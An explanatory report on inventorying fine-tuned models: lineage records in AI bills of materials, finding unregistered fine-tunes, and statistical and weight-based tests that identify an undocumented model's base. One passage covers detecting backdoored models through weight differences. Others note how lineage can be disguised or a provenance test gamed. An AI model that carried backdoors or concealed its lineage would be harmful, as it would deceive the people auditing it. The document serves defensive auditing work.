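The owner should be a named person with a deputy, not a departmental mailbox, because someone has to decide whether to withdraw a model. Five status values would be enough for most organisations: proposed, approved, live, suspended and retired.

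Some details of a public base model will be unavailable. Meta has not published the full dataset behind Llama 3, for example, so the parent model's entry should list its training data as "unknown".

### How bills of materials record a parent

An organisation that shares models with customers or auditors may want to export its entries as AI bills of materials. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation.

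CycloneDX puts the parent in a field called "ancestors", inside a section called "pedigree". The insurer's adapter would look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "polish-claims-replies",
  "version": "3",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "Llama-3-8B-Instruct",
      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "5f0e…77a2"}]
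    }]
  }
}
```

The worked example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* describes a text-to-speech model and its base in the same way, and lists the training data as a separate linked component. It identifies the base by name, version and web links, but an entry modelled on it should also include a hash. The pedigree section can also record variants whose exact relationship is uncertain, according to erlef's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.Pedigree*, the documentation for a programming library that handles the format. That option is useful for an old fine-tune whose maker has left.

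SPDX records a model's parent as a relationship between two items. Its *RelationshipType* page defines "descendantOf" for this link, "trainedOn" for training data and "testedOn" for test data. An adapter should also have a "dependsOn" link to its base, because it cannot run without the base. After an engineer merges the two, the merged model is still a descendant of the base but no longer depends on the original file.

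Neither format guarantees that a file names the parent model. The conformance rules in SPDX's AI profile require exactly one declared licence and one concluded licence for each AI package, but no parent. A file can therefore pass an automatic check but be useless for a recall because it doesn't name the parent.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a voluntary list of minimum elements for these records, 13 of them about models. The hash has its own element, but the list mentions the parent only as an example of what to put in the model's description. A separate, general element can record that one component derives from another. An organisation following the list should use that element to record the parent, because software can search a defined relationship more reliably than a written description.

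The formats are still changing. In January, SPDX (2026) released a candidate for version 3.1 for testing and warned that some features might change before the final release. Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, counts 76 relationship types, up from 59. An organisation would be wise to keep its own inventory as the master record and export to whichever version a customer asks for.

### What public model records leave out

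The 2026 metadata study by Ajibode and colleagues gives the best measure of how often public records omit a model's origin. They searched configuration files, tags and model names in a January 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face for each model's derivation method, and found one for 47.31% of the models. They found a licence for 40.77%.

Ajibode and colleagues could confirm a parent, or starting model, for at most 48% of the 317,133 models, although 93.46% had some text naming one. Training software often fills in the field automatically with a location on the uploader's own computer, such as "/tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x", which is no use to anybody else. After removing entries like these, the researchers could verify 150,951 parent–child pairs. The 48% is an upper limit because a merged model can contribute several pairs.

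That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the study counted a parent only if it was also in the dataset. But the study also left out models with no task label or no accessible configuration file, and those are probably documented even less well.

A missing licence can cause problems for models built on the unlicensed one. After Ajibode and colleagues used a classifier to fill in missing licences, about 37% of the distinct licence patterns they found along chains of models contained an incompatibility. The most common was a parent licensed only for non-commercial use with a child whose licence allowed commercial use. A company that checked only the child's licence would miss the conflict.

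Generating a bill of materials does not supply the missing facts. Erfan and colleagues ran OWASP's generator on the Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The resulting files averaged 54.31 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 68.7. More than a third of the average score came from basic fields, such as the format's name and version, which every file included.

Dataset information appeared in 39.35% of the files and a safety-risk assessment in 9.76%. Almost every file had a description, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) contained more than placeholder text. Some fields, including intended use, were empty in every file. Some uploaders do describe intended uses, so this probably reflects how the generator reads model pages. Erfan and colleagues do not report on a field for the parent model, so a file could score highly without recording its model's lineage.

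An organisation that downloads a public model should record the repository, commit hash and stated parent the same day, because the uploader may later edit or delete the page.

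## Finding the fine-tunes that nobody registered

Most organisations already have fine-tunes in use when they start an inventory, so they have to search for them to make the first list. No single record covers them all. Models trained on a provider's service leave no file, so they have to be found through job records or bills. Finding adapters trained on a laptop means searching for the files themselves, since no bill records them. It makes sense to start with records that a few people can check quickly and leave the sources that take up other people's time until last.

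| Step | Where to look | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tuning jobs and custom models in provider accounts | Names, base models and dates | Accounts the organisation doesn't know about |
| 2 | Bills for training and hosting | Unknown accounts and live models | Free storage, tiny charges and personal cards |
| 3 | GPU job logs | Who trained something, and when | Laptops, rented machines and whether anyone kept the result |
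| 4 | Storage and code repositories | Weight files, adapters and code that calls a fine-tune | Unscanned disks and weights held by providers |
| 5 | Running servers | Models ready to answer requests now | Unknown servers and models loaded only occasionally |
| 6 | Gateway traffic | Which applications use which models | Requests that take another route |
| 7 | Supplier questionnaires | Fine-tunes inside bought products | Whatever the supplier doesn't know or won't disclose |
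| 8 | Staff interviews with an amnesty | Purpose, history and models on personal machines | Whatever people forget or still hide |

Many of the models that a search finds will be abandoned experiments, so somebody has to confirm that a model is in use before counting it as an unlisted fine-tune. Identifying its base model is a separate task.

### Provider accounts and bills

One command retrieves the fine-tuning history of an OpenAI account. According to OpenAI's *List fine-tuning jobs*, the result includes each job's base model, the name of the finished fine-tune, the training file, the dates and the number of billable tokens. These details fill several fields of an inventory entry, but they don't include who started the job or whether anyone uses the model, so the search team still has to ask.

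Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, keeps two lists. AWS's *ListCustomModels* covers fine-tunes made with Bedrock's own training jobs, and can include ones that another account has shared. AWS's *ListImportedModels* covers models that a team trained elsewhere and uploaded, which a search of only the first list would miss. A full search also requires both queries in every region where the organisation uses Bedrock. When Bandara and colleagues found Acme's unlisted classifier, they scanned only the Sydney region, where four models were active, so they would have missed any models in other regions.

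Anyone with fine-tunes at OpenAI should search there soon, because the company is closing its self-service fine-tuning. OpenAI will accept no new jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027, and fine-tunes of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working on 14 January, when their base models shut down. OpenAI emails customers who are using a model it is about to retire. For some companies that email may be the first sign of an unlisted fine-tune, but it could go to someone who has left the company.

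Some teams will rebuild their models elsewhere. Microsoft invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data to its Foundry platform and fine-tune GPT-4o there. A team that accepted may have versions of the same fine-tune in two accounts, so finding one is a reason to look for the other.

The finance department can help find accounts that nobody mentioned by searching invoices and expense claims for AI providers and companies that rent out GPUs, the processors used for training. Hosting charges are also good evidence that a model is deployed. However, Microsoft charges by the hour only for deployed fine-tunes and stores the rest for free, so a hosting bill will omit models that an employee could quickly deploy.

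Training charges can be too small to notice. The insurer in the earlier example trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, which would take about a quarter of an hour on one H100 at the chip speed in the European Commission's example. At $2 an hour, that costs less than $1, and a run five times less efficient would cost less than $3. Searching for charges above $100 would miss it, so it is better to search the line descriptions for terms such as "fine-tuning" and "custom model".

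### Job logs, files and servers

On a shared computing cluster, a scheduling program records who ran each job, when, and on how many GPUs. Job names and script names often contain words such as "finetune", "lora" or "sft" (supervised fine-tuning). The team can pick out these jobs first, then ask the heaviest remaining users what they were running. A log entry shows that training took place, but the person may have since deleted the resulting model. Administrators may also delete old logs, so the lack of an entry is weak evidence that no training took place in earlier years.

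File scans are the best way to find adapters, as long as the team removes any minimum file size. PEFT, a widely used library for training adapters, saves a small settings file called `adapter_config.json` beside the weights. For an adapter like the insurer's, it would include lines like these:

```json
{
  "peft_type": "LORA",
  "base_model_name_or_path": "meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct",
  "r": 16,
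  "target_modules": ["q_proj", "v_proj"]
}
```

The second line often names the base model, although it may give only the path to a folder on the computer where the training ran. A scanner can often identify an adapter from its weights file, even if somebody has renamed the file and lost the settings. Files in the common safetensors format begin with a list of the matrices they contain, and LoRA matrices usually have "lora_A" or "lora_B" in their names. The scanner can read that list without loading the rest of the file. It should also look inside compressed archives, container images (packaged copies of software ready to run) and old revisions of code repositories. These checks won't detect an adapter that someone has merged into its base model.

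An organisation can search its code for fine-tunes that a provider hosts. OpenAI's names for them start with "ft:", followed by the base model and usually a label for the account, so searching for "ft:gpt" finds applications that call them. An unfamiliar account label suggests that the fine-tune belongs to a contractor or to an employee's personal account.

Commercial scanners can find some unregistered fine-tunes, but a scan that finds none may have searched the wrong place. *Detect Shadow AI*, the manual for JFrog's scanner, describes a scan that covers only the repositories an administrator has selected and recognises only model packages. The scan could easily miss an adapter that an engineer saved among ordinary code files.

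Next, the team should query each running server for the models it has loaded. Much model-serving software can return this list, and vLLM, a popular open-source program, includes adapters as well as the base model. A loaded model is stronger evidence of use than a file on a disk. But the list only covers the moment of the query, so it can miss an adapter that a server loads only for a monthly report.

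Repeating the check improves the chance of finding a model that runs only some of the time. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports an experiment with AI agents on a Windows computer in which a scan caught an intermittently running agent only about one time in three. If each check independently had the same chance of finding a model, the chance of missing it k times in a row would be (2/3)ᵏ, which falls below 5% after eight checks. The checks should be at different times of day and month, because eight checks at 3 a.m. on Sundays could all miss a model that runs only during office hours.

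### Traffic and suppliers

Some organisations send their requests to AI models through a gateway, a server that can log and control those requests. The logs show which applications use a model and how heavily, which helps the organisation decide what to test first. The logs need to record the model name given in each request, because the server's address doesn't identify which adapter was used.

Traffic logs miss a lot of model use. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run open-weight models on an employee's own computer, so they create no outside traffic to log. The logs can also miss staff who use a relay, a service that forwards requests to a provider from an unrelated web address. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes a detector that runs on the employee's computer and reads settings such as `OPENAI_BASE_URL`, which tells software where to send its requests. Any unfamiliar address there is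 worth asking the employee about.

Logs can also contain private information. In the Acme demonstration, Bandara and colleagues scanned 2,847 records of AI activity and found 43 email addresses and 112 full names that nobody had removed. A search team needs only the model name, the application and the date, and copying whole conversations into a spreadsheet would create a new privacy problem.

These technical searches reveal little about bought software, so the organisation has to ask its suppliers. A useful questionnaire is more specific than "Do you use AI?" and covers which base model and version the product uses, whether anybody has trained the model further, whether that training used the customer's data, and how the supplier announces changes. Some suppliers buy their AI from another company and won't know the answers. The organisation can ask them for better information when the contract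 is due for renewal.

### Why people don't register their models

Interviews work better if the interviewer understands why people skip the form. Slow approval is an obvious reason. If approval takes six weeks and training takes fifteen minutes, some people will train first. Zapier's *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report* draws on a survey of 200 technical leaders and practitioners at companies with at least 1,000 employees, and concludes that manual reviews and central approval boards can't keep pace with the way people use AI. Zapier sells automation software, so it benefits from that conclusion. But Arko-Adjei (2026), in *Shadow AI Is Exposing the Same Failures Teams Have Ignored For Years*, compares shadow AI to two familiar security problems, password sharing and unauthorised cloud storage, which staff also adopted when the official route slowed them down. The article is a consultant's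 opinion piece, though a very plausible one.

Cheap computing matters for the same reason. Hardly anyone asks permission to spend a dollar training a model, whereas an employee who needed $50,000 would have to ask a manager, and the request would leave a record.

Many unlisted fine-tunes probably began as experiments. Bandara and colleagues describe prototypes that developers build in their own environments and that end up in products without a formal review. For example, an analyst trains an adapter to see whether it can sort complaints. It works, two colleagues ask for a copy, and eventually the department depends on it. The adapter goes unregistered because the form is due when someone decides to deploy a model, and no one ever made that decision.

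Some people may not know that they have made a fine-tune. *Detecting Shadow AI* argues that AI agents make building new tools almost effortless and that the agents act with their user's permissions. Someone who asks a coding agent to make a text classifier more accurate could get a fine-tune without asking for one. Interviewers will therefore learn more by asking which tools the team would miss if they stopped working tomorrow, who built them, and what happens when they give a bad answer than by opening with "Have you fine-tuned a model?"

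#### Why punishing disclosure makes the list worse

An employee with an unlisted model can either disclose it or keep quiet. Let F be the punishment, L the loss of a useful tool and q the chance that a search finds the model anyway. If the organisation punishes people who come forward and switches their models off, the expected costs are

disclosing: F + L

keeping quiet: q(F + L)

Because q is less than one, keeping quiet is always cheaper. Increasing the punishment doesn't help, since it raises both costs in proportion.

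Under an amnesty, a team that discloses a model avoids F but still faces L. The team is then better off disclosing only if L is less than q(F + L). If q, the chance of discovery, is 20%, F has to be more than four times L. An amnesty that ends with every disclosed model being switched off could therefore fail, especially for the models people rely on most. Letting a team keep a low-risk model while somebody tests it makes L much smaller. This is also realistic, since *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a study of 27 unapproved IT systems in which the organisations phased out some after finding them, replaced others, and kept the rest under the management of the IT department or the business unit.

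Real employees don't calculate like this, and the formula leaves out loyalty, embarrassment and fear of looking foolish. Some evidence suggests that people are most secretive about the uses that matter most. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 52% of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. Punishment also gives people a reason to move models to personal accounts and laptops, where most of the other searches can't find them.

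An amnesty needs a closing date and a named person to contact. It should cover failing to register a model or skipping approval, but not deliberate harm or hiding the model after the deadline. The organisation should keep the right to suspend a dangerous model at once. Otherwise it might learn that a fine-tune is leaking medical records and feel bound by the amnesty to leave it running.

### What surveys of unapproved AI count

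Many surveys cover unapproved AI, but most count chatbots and other tools, not models. Companies that sell products for managing AI paid for many of these surveys. BetaNews' *Organizations struggle to manage shadow AI* reports a survey by Cato Networks, a network security company. Adebayo (2026), in *Shadow AI is already inside your company*, gives figures that the security company Reco collected through its own monitoring. Larridin, which sells software for measuring AI use, published the *State of Enterprise AI Report* (2026), and Snyk, which sells security scans, published *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026). The table adds two large surveys of workers that *Detecting Shadow AI* cites.

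| Sponsor | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and LinkedIn, 2024 | 31,000 people | AI tools that staff bring to work | 78% of AI users bring their own |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | 48,000 people worldwide | AI tools that staff use for work | 70% use free public tools, 42% use ones their employer provides |
| Cato Networks | 600 IT leaders | Unauthorised AI tools | 61% had found some; 26% had monitoring in place |
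| Reco, 2026 | Tools seen by Reco's own monitoring | AI tools without IT oversight | 80% of the tools |
| Larridin, 2026 | 364 leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees | Complete inventories of AI applications | 38% have one |
| Snyk, 2026 | Over 3,000 customer accounts and 1.39 million code repositories | Declared datasets, where an organisation has deployed a model | 51% declare at least one |

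These surveys are good evidence that staff use AI without telling anyone, but none of them measures how often staff fine-tune models.

Larridin's figure comes closest to measuring how many companies have complete inventories. But it covers applications, not the models behind them, and it is based on what leaders believe. A review of 107 studies, cited in *Detecting Shadow AI*, concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much unapproved technology their companies use. The proportion of large companies with a complete list of their fine-tunes may well be below 38%.

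Snyk's figure comes from scans of code, so it depends less on anyone's memory. Snyk interprets it to mean that about half of organisations with a deployed model have no visible link in their code between the model and the data that trained or fine-tuned it. That half includes companies with no fine-tunes at all, because a company that only calls a commercial chatbot has no training data of its own to declare. The "two-thirds" in Snyk's title refers to agent frameworks, databases and other components that a list of models leaves out, not to the share of models that are unlisted.

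### Estimating how many remain

An organisation can roughly estimate how many fine-tuned models it has by searching for them twice. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose that one search finds 30 models and another finds 25, with 15 in common. The first search had already found 15 of the second search's 25 models, or 60%. If the second search is a fair sample of all the models, the first search found about 60% of the total, so the total is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. In general, if the searches find n₁ and n₂ models with m in common, the estimated total is

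N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 30 × 25 / 15 = 50

The two searches found 40 different models (30 + 25 − 15), which leaves about 10 unfound. With numbers this small, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise. A standard 95% range for the total is roughly 40 to 60, so anywhere from zero to about 20 models could still be missing.

The method assumes that finding a model in one search doesn't change its chance of turning up in the other. The two teams should work separately, in the same few weeks, and without seeing each other's lists. If the interviewers visit only people named in the job logs, the overlap will be high and the estimate low, even if people missing from the logs have many fine-tuned models on their laptops.

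Models hidden from both searches also make the estimate too low. If another 20 adapters are on personal laptops that neither team can reach, the calculation still gives 50, but the true total is 70 and 30 models have not been found.

The same error occurs when some models are merely hard to find. Suppose a company has 40 models in its main cloud account, where each of two searches finds 70% of them, and 40 on forgotten servers, where each finds 10%. Each search finds 28 + 4 = 32 models, and about 20 appear in both. The estimated total is 32 × 32 / 20, or about 51, when there are 80. The searches find 44 different models between them, so the team would think that seven were still missing when 36 were. Unlisted fine-tunes are likely to follow this pattern, since the ones people have hidden or forgotten are hard for everyone to find.

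The formula can also overestimate the total. A list of OpenAI jobs and a scan of the organisation's own disks will barely overlap, because they find different kinds of model, so the estimate will be far too high. It is better to make two separate estimates, one comparing the job list with interviews about models on providers' services, and the other comparing the disk scan with interviews about models the organisation stores itself. Poor matching also inflates the estimate. If the team fails to recognise three of the 15 shared models because one list uses file names and the other uses nicknames, the estimated total rises from 50 to about 63. Matching by hash prevents this for stored files, and matching by job ID prevents it for models on a provider's service.

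A third search is a useful check on the estimate from the first two. If the team estimated that ten models remained and the next round of interviews finds 14, the estimate was too low, and the team should find out where those 14 were before it searches the same places again.

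## Working out which base model an undocumented fine-tune came from

A search for unlisted models will usually find some whose origin nobody remembers. Identifying their base models is worthwhile because a fine-tuned model inherits faults and obligations from its base. Ogawa and colleagues point out that this inheritance runs one way. A flaw in the base can affect its fine-tunes, but a flaw introduced during fine-tuning does not affect the base. An investigator therefore needs to know which model came first as well as which models are related.

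*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) explains that when an audit finds a problem in a base model, an organisation has to find every other model derived from it and withdraw, retrain or protect them. Organisations also need to know a model's origin to comply with licences, since a ban on commercial use can still apply several generations later.

The base model also helps in detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger phrase switches on. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tune's. The main directions of the difference correspond to behaviour the model learned during fine-tuning. Their software measures how closely the running model's internal activity lines up with those directions and flags anything outside the normal range. Across nine kinds of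 backdoored model, it flagged 93% to 100% of the answers that a trigger had produced, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless prompts. When they analysed the fine-tune's weights without subtracting a base, the results ranged from perfect to almost random. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a second method that also needs the base model, because it compares the two models' internal activity on ordinary text.

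### Reading the configuration file

The cheapest evidence is often in a small text file. Hugging Face's standard software needs a file called `config.json` to load a model, and this file sometimes names the parent. Ajibode and colleagues give the example of a public chatbot called rockchatbot, whose file includes these lines:

```json
{
  "_name_or_path": "microsoft/DialoGPT-small",
  "model_type": "gpt2",
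  "n_embd": 768,
  "n_layer": 12
}
```

The first line gives a Microsoft model as the starting point. The last two give the model's shape, which can rule out candidates. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and represents each piece of text with 4,096 numbers, so no ordinary fine-tune of it would have 12 layers and 768 numbers. A matching shape is much weaker evidence, because different models can share a shape, as the raw and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B do.

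The other settings can show how the model was made. Ajibode and colleagues found that derived models often lose general text-generation settings, such as temperature, and gain more specific ones, such as quantization settings. The classifier they used to fill gaps in public records identified a model's type correctly 97.7% of the time, but a "type" is a broad design such as GPT-2, which thousands of models share.

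Anyone can edit a configuration file or copy one from another model, so the base model listed in it is best treated as the first candidate to test.

### Comparing the weights

An investigator who has both models' weights can subtract the candidate base model's weights from the fine-tune's, one matrix at a time. The differences will be about as large as the weights themselves if the candidate is unrelated, and usually much smaller if it is the base model. Some matrices may be identical, which is close to conclusive because two separate training runs would not produce the same millions of numbers.

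This comparison can also reveal an adapter that has been merged into its base model. A rank-16 LoRA adapter's correction, BA, passes its input through only 16 numbers, so its rank, the number of independent directions in which it can change the output, is at most 16. Full fine-tuning normally produces a difference of much higher rank.

The investigator measures the rank by calculating the difference's singular values, which show how strongly a matrix stretches its input along each of a set of directions. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 4,096 singular values, but for a merged rank-16 adapter, only 16 of them should be substantial. The rest will be tiny rather than zero, because the computer rounds the merged weights when it saves them.

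The sharp drop after the sixteenth value appears only if the candidate is the right one. Suppose that the adapter's true base is the instruction-tuned Llama and the investigator subtracts the raw Llama instead. The result is

W_suspect − W_raw = BA + (W_instruct − W_raw)

The part in brackets contains everything Meta changed in that matrix during instruction training, and it will normally hide the low rank of BA. A clear drop is therefore evidence of both the parent and the method. The investigator can also rebuild a working adapter from the difference, but its hash will not match the original's, because many different adapter files have exactly the same effect. For example, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves BA unchanged.

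A grandparent's weights may also be close to the suspect's. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, consider somebody who presents a grandparent as the direct parent to claim credit for a model. Their method builds a third model from the weights

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

where θ_P and θ_C are the weights of the supposed parent and child, and θ₀ is the set of weights from which the parent's own training began. They give probe inputs to all three models and check whether the knowledge that the child kept, plus the knowledge in the third model, adds up to the parent's. They present this match as a necessary condition for parentage, so a failure counts against a claimed parent more than a pass counts in its favour. The method also needs θ₀, which the parent's developer may never have published.

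### Spectral signatures

Subtracting one model's weights from the other's works only if their matrices line up. It fails if somebody has removed layers, and it can mislead if they have rearranged the weights in a way that leaves the model's answers unchanged. Comparing the models' spectral signatures avoids both problems because it uses singular values instead of individual weights.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, rely on earlier findings that fine-tuning mostly affects directions with small singular values. The large ones, which reflect what the model learned in pretraining, stay fairly stable. However, somebody could disguise a model by multiplying its query matrix by some matrix P and its key matrix by the inverse of Pᵀ (P with its rows and columns swapped). With a suitable P, the model would work exactly as before, although both matrices would have new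 singular values. Wang and colleagues therefore use the product of the two matrices, in which the disguise cancels out:

(PW_q)ᵀ (Pᵀ)⁻¹W_k = W_qᵀ Pᵀ (Pᵀ)⁻¹ W_k = W_qᵀ W_k

They do the same with another pair of attention matrices, then match the two models' layers, allowing for missing or extra ones.

The method judged most of 55 model pairs correctly, with an F1 score of 0.987 out of 1. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged models that really are derivatives) and recall (the share of derivatives that the test flags). The score is somewhat inflated because Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised it on those same pairs. The pairs also covered only two base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The method did still recognise a Llama model after 70% of its weights had been removed and it had been retrained.

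Wang and colleagues applied the method to a public dispute over Pangu-Pro-MoE, a model from the Chinese company Huawei. Pangu-Pro-MoE most closely matched Qwen2.5-14B and a mathematics model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-14B. They call this a potential connection that needs further evidence. Even if the connection is real, the result only narrows the parent down to a family of models.

A simpler signature uses one number per matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. This equals the square root of the sum of its squared weights, so it is quick to calculate. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) lists these numbers layer by layer and measures how closely two models' lists rise and fall together. Across more than 110 pairs, models with the same base scored highest, models of different sizes from the same series came next, and unrelated models scored lowest.

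Three older weight fingerprints also identified models with a shared base, but they could not reliably separate the other two groups. That matters if an investigator is deciding whether an unfamiliar model belongs to the Qwen series. The older methods may be good enough for the more common question of whether a fine-tune came from a particular base.

None of these methods is likely to identify the teacher of a distilled model, since they all rely on inherited weights.

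### Testing a model from its answers

If a supplier or provider holds the weights, the investigator has only the model's answers. Nikolić and colleagues developed Model Provenance Testing for this situation. It relies on fine-tuned models continuing to make many of the same small word choices as their parents, and it works as follows:

1. The investigator picks one or more candidate parents, along with some control models that are similar in purpose to the candidates but unrelated to the suspect.
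2. The investigator prepares short random prompts with no obvious continuation. "The capital of France is" would be useless, because almost every model continues with "Paris".
3. Every model receives the same prompts, and the investigator records the token that each one considers most likely to come next.
4. For each candidate and control, the investigator calculates the share of prompts on which it chose the same token as the suspect.
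5. A statistical test then checks whether the suspect agrees with the candidate significantly more often than with every control.

Suppose that on 1,000 prompts the suspect agrees with the candidate 520 times and with the closest control 430 times. The average of the two rates is 0.475, so the standard test gives

z = (0.52 − 0.43) / √(2 × 0.475 × 0.525 / 1,000) ≈ 4.0

If the two true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large in the candidate's favour about three times in 100,000. The investigator repeats the test for every control, so Nikolić and colleagues apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets stricter limits when there are more comparisons. With ten controls, the smallest probability must be below 0.5%, the next below 0.56%, and so on up to 5% for the largest.

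They evaluated the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer. With 3,000 prompts per model, precision was 90% to 95% and recall was 80% to 90%. Choosing prompts on which the candidates and controls tended to disagree gave similar results with only 500 prompts per model.

Using more prompts raises recall but slightly lowers precision, because the test begins to detect faint similarities that have causes other than a shared base model. For example, two unrelated medical models may agree unusually often because they learned from the same textbooks. The statistics can rule out chance as the explanation for a similarity, but not shared training data.

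The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% on a set of general-purpose models and below 10% on a more varied set. If the candidate is a medical model and all the controls are general ones, any medical suspect will look as if it descends from the candidate. But including a control that itself descends from the candidate can hide a real relationship.

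### Two newer alternatives

Model Provenance Testing can also fail when some models receive prompts in a chat template and others don't. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compared it with a method of its own on 770 pairs of models, using AUC, the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Model Provenance Testing had an AUC of 0.988 when every model received raw prompts, but only 0.556 when each model received prompts in its usual format, which meant that many pairs mixed raw prompts with chat templates. An investigator who can control the format should therefore use the same one for all the models, but many commercial services don't allow this.

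Stemma copes better because it uses multiple-choice questions. Like a teacher checking for copying in an exam, it looks for shared wrong answers, which are more revealing than shared right ones. It selects 40 questions from a set of 3,000. The candidate base model must answer each one confidently and wrongly, even when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model must rarely give the same answer. The software then tests the undocumented model on these questions. In one demonstration, a related model matched 39 of the candidate's 40 answers and an unrelated one matched 10. With 40 random questions, the figures were much closer, at 32 and 21.

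Stemma's AUC was 0.967 when each model received its usual format, and it found 87.8% of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. It needs only ordinary text from the suspect model, but it also needs the candidate base model's internal scores for each answer option, which are easy to get if that model is open-weight. It can't show which of two related models came first. Zhang and colleagues warn against using its score as the only basis for an accusation, and note that somebody who knew where the questions came from could train a model to answer them differently.

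Both methods are more likely to produce a false match as the list of candidates grows. If each comparison has an independent 1% chance of a false match, checking a model against 50 unrelated candidates gives a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ chance of at least one, or about 39%. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing all the candidates together. The method checks whether the closest candidate is more similar to the model than chance would explain. If so, it moves that candidate into a set of likely ancestors and tests the rest again, stopping when no remaining candidate passes. The set can include several ancestors, which suits merged models and long chains of fine-tunes.

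Qiu and colleagues prove that, with enough prompts, the set will contain every true ancestor among the candidates with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. In tests with 50 candidates, two of them true ancestors, the set contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. The main experiments used 100,000 prompts, and results levelled off somewhere between 15,000 and 70,000. The guarantee covers only listed candidates. If the true parent is missing, the method may pick one of that parent's other descendants, or return an empty set that somebody could mistake for proof of independent training.

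| Method | What the investigator needs | Result | Main reported performance | Largest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Provenance Testing | Next tokens from every model | The most likely parent, or none | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall | 4 billion parameters |
| Stemma | Answer scores from the candidate, text from the suspect | A similarity score | 87.8% of related pairs found, 1% of unrelated pairs wrongly flagged | 14 billion |
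| Provenance set | Answers from every model to many thousands of prompts | A set of likely ancestors | Both ancestors found in 96% of tests with 50 candidates | 3 billion |

The performance figures come from different collections of models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. All three sets of experiments used models far smaller than the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model that Thomson is based on.

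### Putting several generations in order

Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which one is the parent. Ogawa and colleagues solve this by looking for traces of training data. Fine-tuning a model on a dataset makes that dataset's text more predictable to it, and models later fine-tuned from it tend to keep some of this effect. They measure predictability by the average log-likelihood per token, a negative number that moves closer to zero as text becomes more predictable.

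Suppose an insurer fine-tuned a base model on policy documents, then fine-tuned the result on claims letters. The invented scores below show the pattern.

| Model | Policy documents | Claims letters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Policy model | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Claims model | −1.2 | −1.1 |

A direct parent should differ from its child on only one dataset, the one used in the last round of training. Ogawa and colleagues use this to score each possible parent. They take the largest improvement from parent to child and subtract the second-largest improvement or the size of the largest decline, whichever is greater.

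The claims model improves on the policy model by 0.9 on claims letters and zero on policy documents, so the score for the policy model as its parent is 0.9. It improves on the base model by 0.9 and 0.8 respectively, so the score for the base model as its parent is only 0.1. The policy model is therefore the better candidate for parent. The score for the reverse relationship, with the claims model as parent of the policy model, is −0.9. An algorithm then finds the family tree with the highest total score.

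Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 small trees. When they used the actual training examples, it identified 74% of parents correctly, compared with roughly 17% for random guessing on most of the trees. With similar text that was not in the training data, accuracy fell to 55.8%, only slightly better than the 50.7% from a simple comparison of outputs. For the trees that started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy was 23.3%, well below the simple comparison's 56.7%.

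The method also assumes that the investigator knows the original base model and every fine-tuning task, that no model is missing from the tree, and that nobody has merged any models. If the insurer had deleted its policy model, the algorithm would assign the claims model the wrong parent. These conditions are realistic for a team reconstructing its own recent work, which is also the team most likely to still have the training data, but they rarely hold for an anonymous download.

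The task is much easier with access to the weights. In the same experiments, linking each model to those with the closest weights recovered every parent–child connection, but not which model was the parent. An investigator who also knows the original base model can work that out, because every link must lead away from the base.

### What the error rates mean in practice

Suppose a company learns of a serious flaw in a base model and has 20 undocumented derivatives of it in use. A provenance test with 85% recall would find 17 of them. The company would leave the other three flawed models running, possibly with a clean test result on file.

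False alarms depend on how many unrelated models the company tests. The table assumes that the test wrongly flags 1% of them.

| Unrelated models tested | Derivatives found | False alarms | Share of flagged models that are derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 of 20 | 0.2 | 99% |
| 200 | 17 of 20 | 2 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 17 of 20 | 10 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 17 of 20 | 50 | 25% |

The test is equally good in every row, but its precision falls from 99% to 25% because derivatives become rarer among the models tested. A benchmark's precision figure therefore applies only to collections with a similar proportion of derivatives. An organisation can make a match more likely to be correct by first using configuration files to rule out models with the wrong shape. It should then confirm each match by comparing weights, if it has them, before making a team retrain a model.

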